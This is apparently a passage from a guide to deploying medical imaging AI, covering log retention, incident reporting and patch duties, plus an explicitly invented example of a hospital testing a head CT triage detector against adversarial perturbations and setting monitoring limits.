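The last check needs old logs. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a tumour that a detector missed may not cause symptoms for a year or more. A hospital would do better to keep the score and digest for as long as it keeps the scan.

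### Reporting an incident

In the United States, hospitals generally have ten working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, and manufacturers have 30 days. Under the European device rules, manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if a patient has died or unexpectedly become much worse.

These duties begin only when someone suspects the device, so a hospital could easily treat an attack as an ordinary miss and never report it. A sensible internal rule is to compare digests whenever the detector gives a low score to a scan that shows obvious disease. The comparison takes minutes, and a perturbation would produce this kind of mismatch between score and image.

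Section 524B also requires makers to have a procedure for handling weaknesses that researchers report before any patient is harmed, and to issue patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible. Patching a likelihood model may mean retraining it, which takes time. Until the new version is ready, the maker can tell hospitals to rely less on the score.

### An illustration: releasing a head CT triage tool

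The following tool, results and limits are invented. A hospital takes 100 emergency head CT scans a day on three scanners, and 11% of the patients have an emergency. The tool is a detector, trained on healthy scans, that scores small regions of each scan by their likelihood. Its maker suggests two uses, moving flagged scans to the front of the queue and labelling the rest normal so that nobody has to read them.

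The hospital asks for tests on its own scanners, with the threshold fixed beforehand. The attack tests use ε = 2 HU, with altered values rounded as they would be in a stored file. Fresh blood stays clearly visible in the attacked scans, but this ε would be too large for judging early strokes.

| Evidence | Needed to reorder the queue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies found, out of 300 | At least 80% | 85% |
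| False alarms on each scanner, 500 scans each | At most 20% | 13%, 15%, 17% |
| Small bleeds found, out of 100 | At least 50% | 58% |
| Emergencies found under attack | Measured and disclosed | 12% |
| False alarms under attack | Measured and disclosed | 88% |

The hospital refuses the second use, and would even if attacks were impossible. Among 1,000 patients, the tool would leave about 773 scans unflagged, and 16 or 17 of these (one in 47) would show an emergency, which is far too many to leave unread. The attack results strengthen the case for refusal, because an attacker could hide almost any bleed.

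It allows the first use with conditions. A radiologist reads every scan and records an opinion before seeing the score. Doctors can mark a patient as urgent whatever the tool reports. Any scan that has waited 45 minutes moves to the front of the queue, which limits the delay from either an ordinary miss or an attack. The poor results under attack don't rule out this use, because the worst likely outcome of a hidden bleed is a delay of known length. A hospital with a queue of several days and no such limit should decide differently.

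Reading every scan also lets the hospital continuously measure sensitivity, the share of emergencies found by radiologists that the tool flagged. At about 330 emergencies a month, if the tool's true sensitivity is 85%, its measured sensitivity would fall below 80% by chance in fewer than one month in 100. The hospital writes the limits down before the tool goes live.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
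| Monthly sensitivity below 80% | Switch the tool off until the maker explains the fall |
| Average score on one scanner shifts by 0.3 standard deviations or more for two days | Stop using the tool on that scanner and set the threshold again |
| Fewer than 10 or more than 40 flags in a day, against 23 expected | Return to the order of arrival that day and investigate |
| A scored file does not match the scanner's copy | Re-read the scanner's copy, then check all scans that took the same route |
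| A confirmed malicious change | Switch the tool off, tell the maker and report any harm |
| The maker retrains the model | Repeat all five tests before using the new version |

The hospital would reconsider letting the detector label scans as normal only if its miss rate fell to one the hospital would accept from a radiologist, its sensitivity under attack stayed close to its sensitivity without one, and the scanners digitally signed their images. The attack tests would have to include an attack designed for both the new version of the detector and any filter that screens its inputs.
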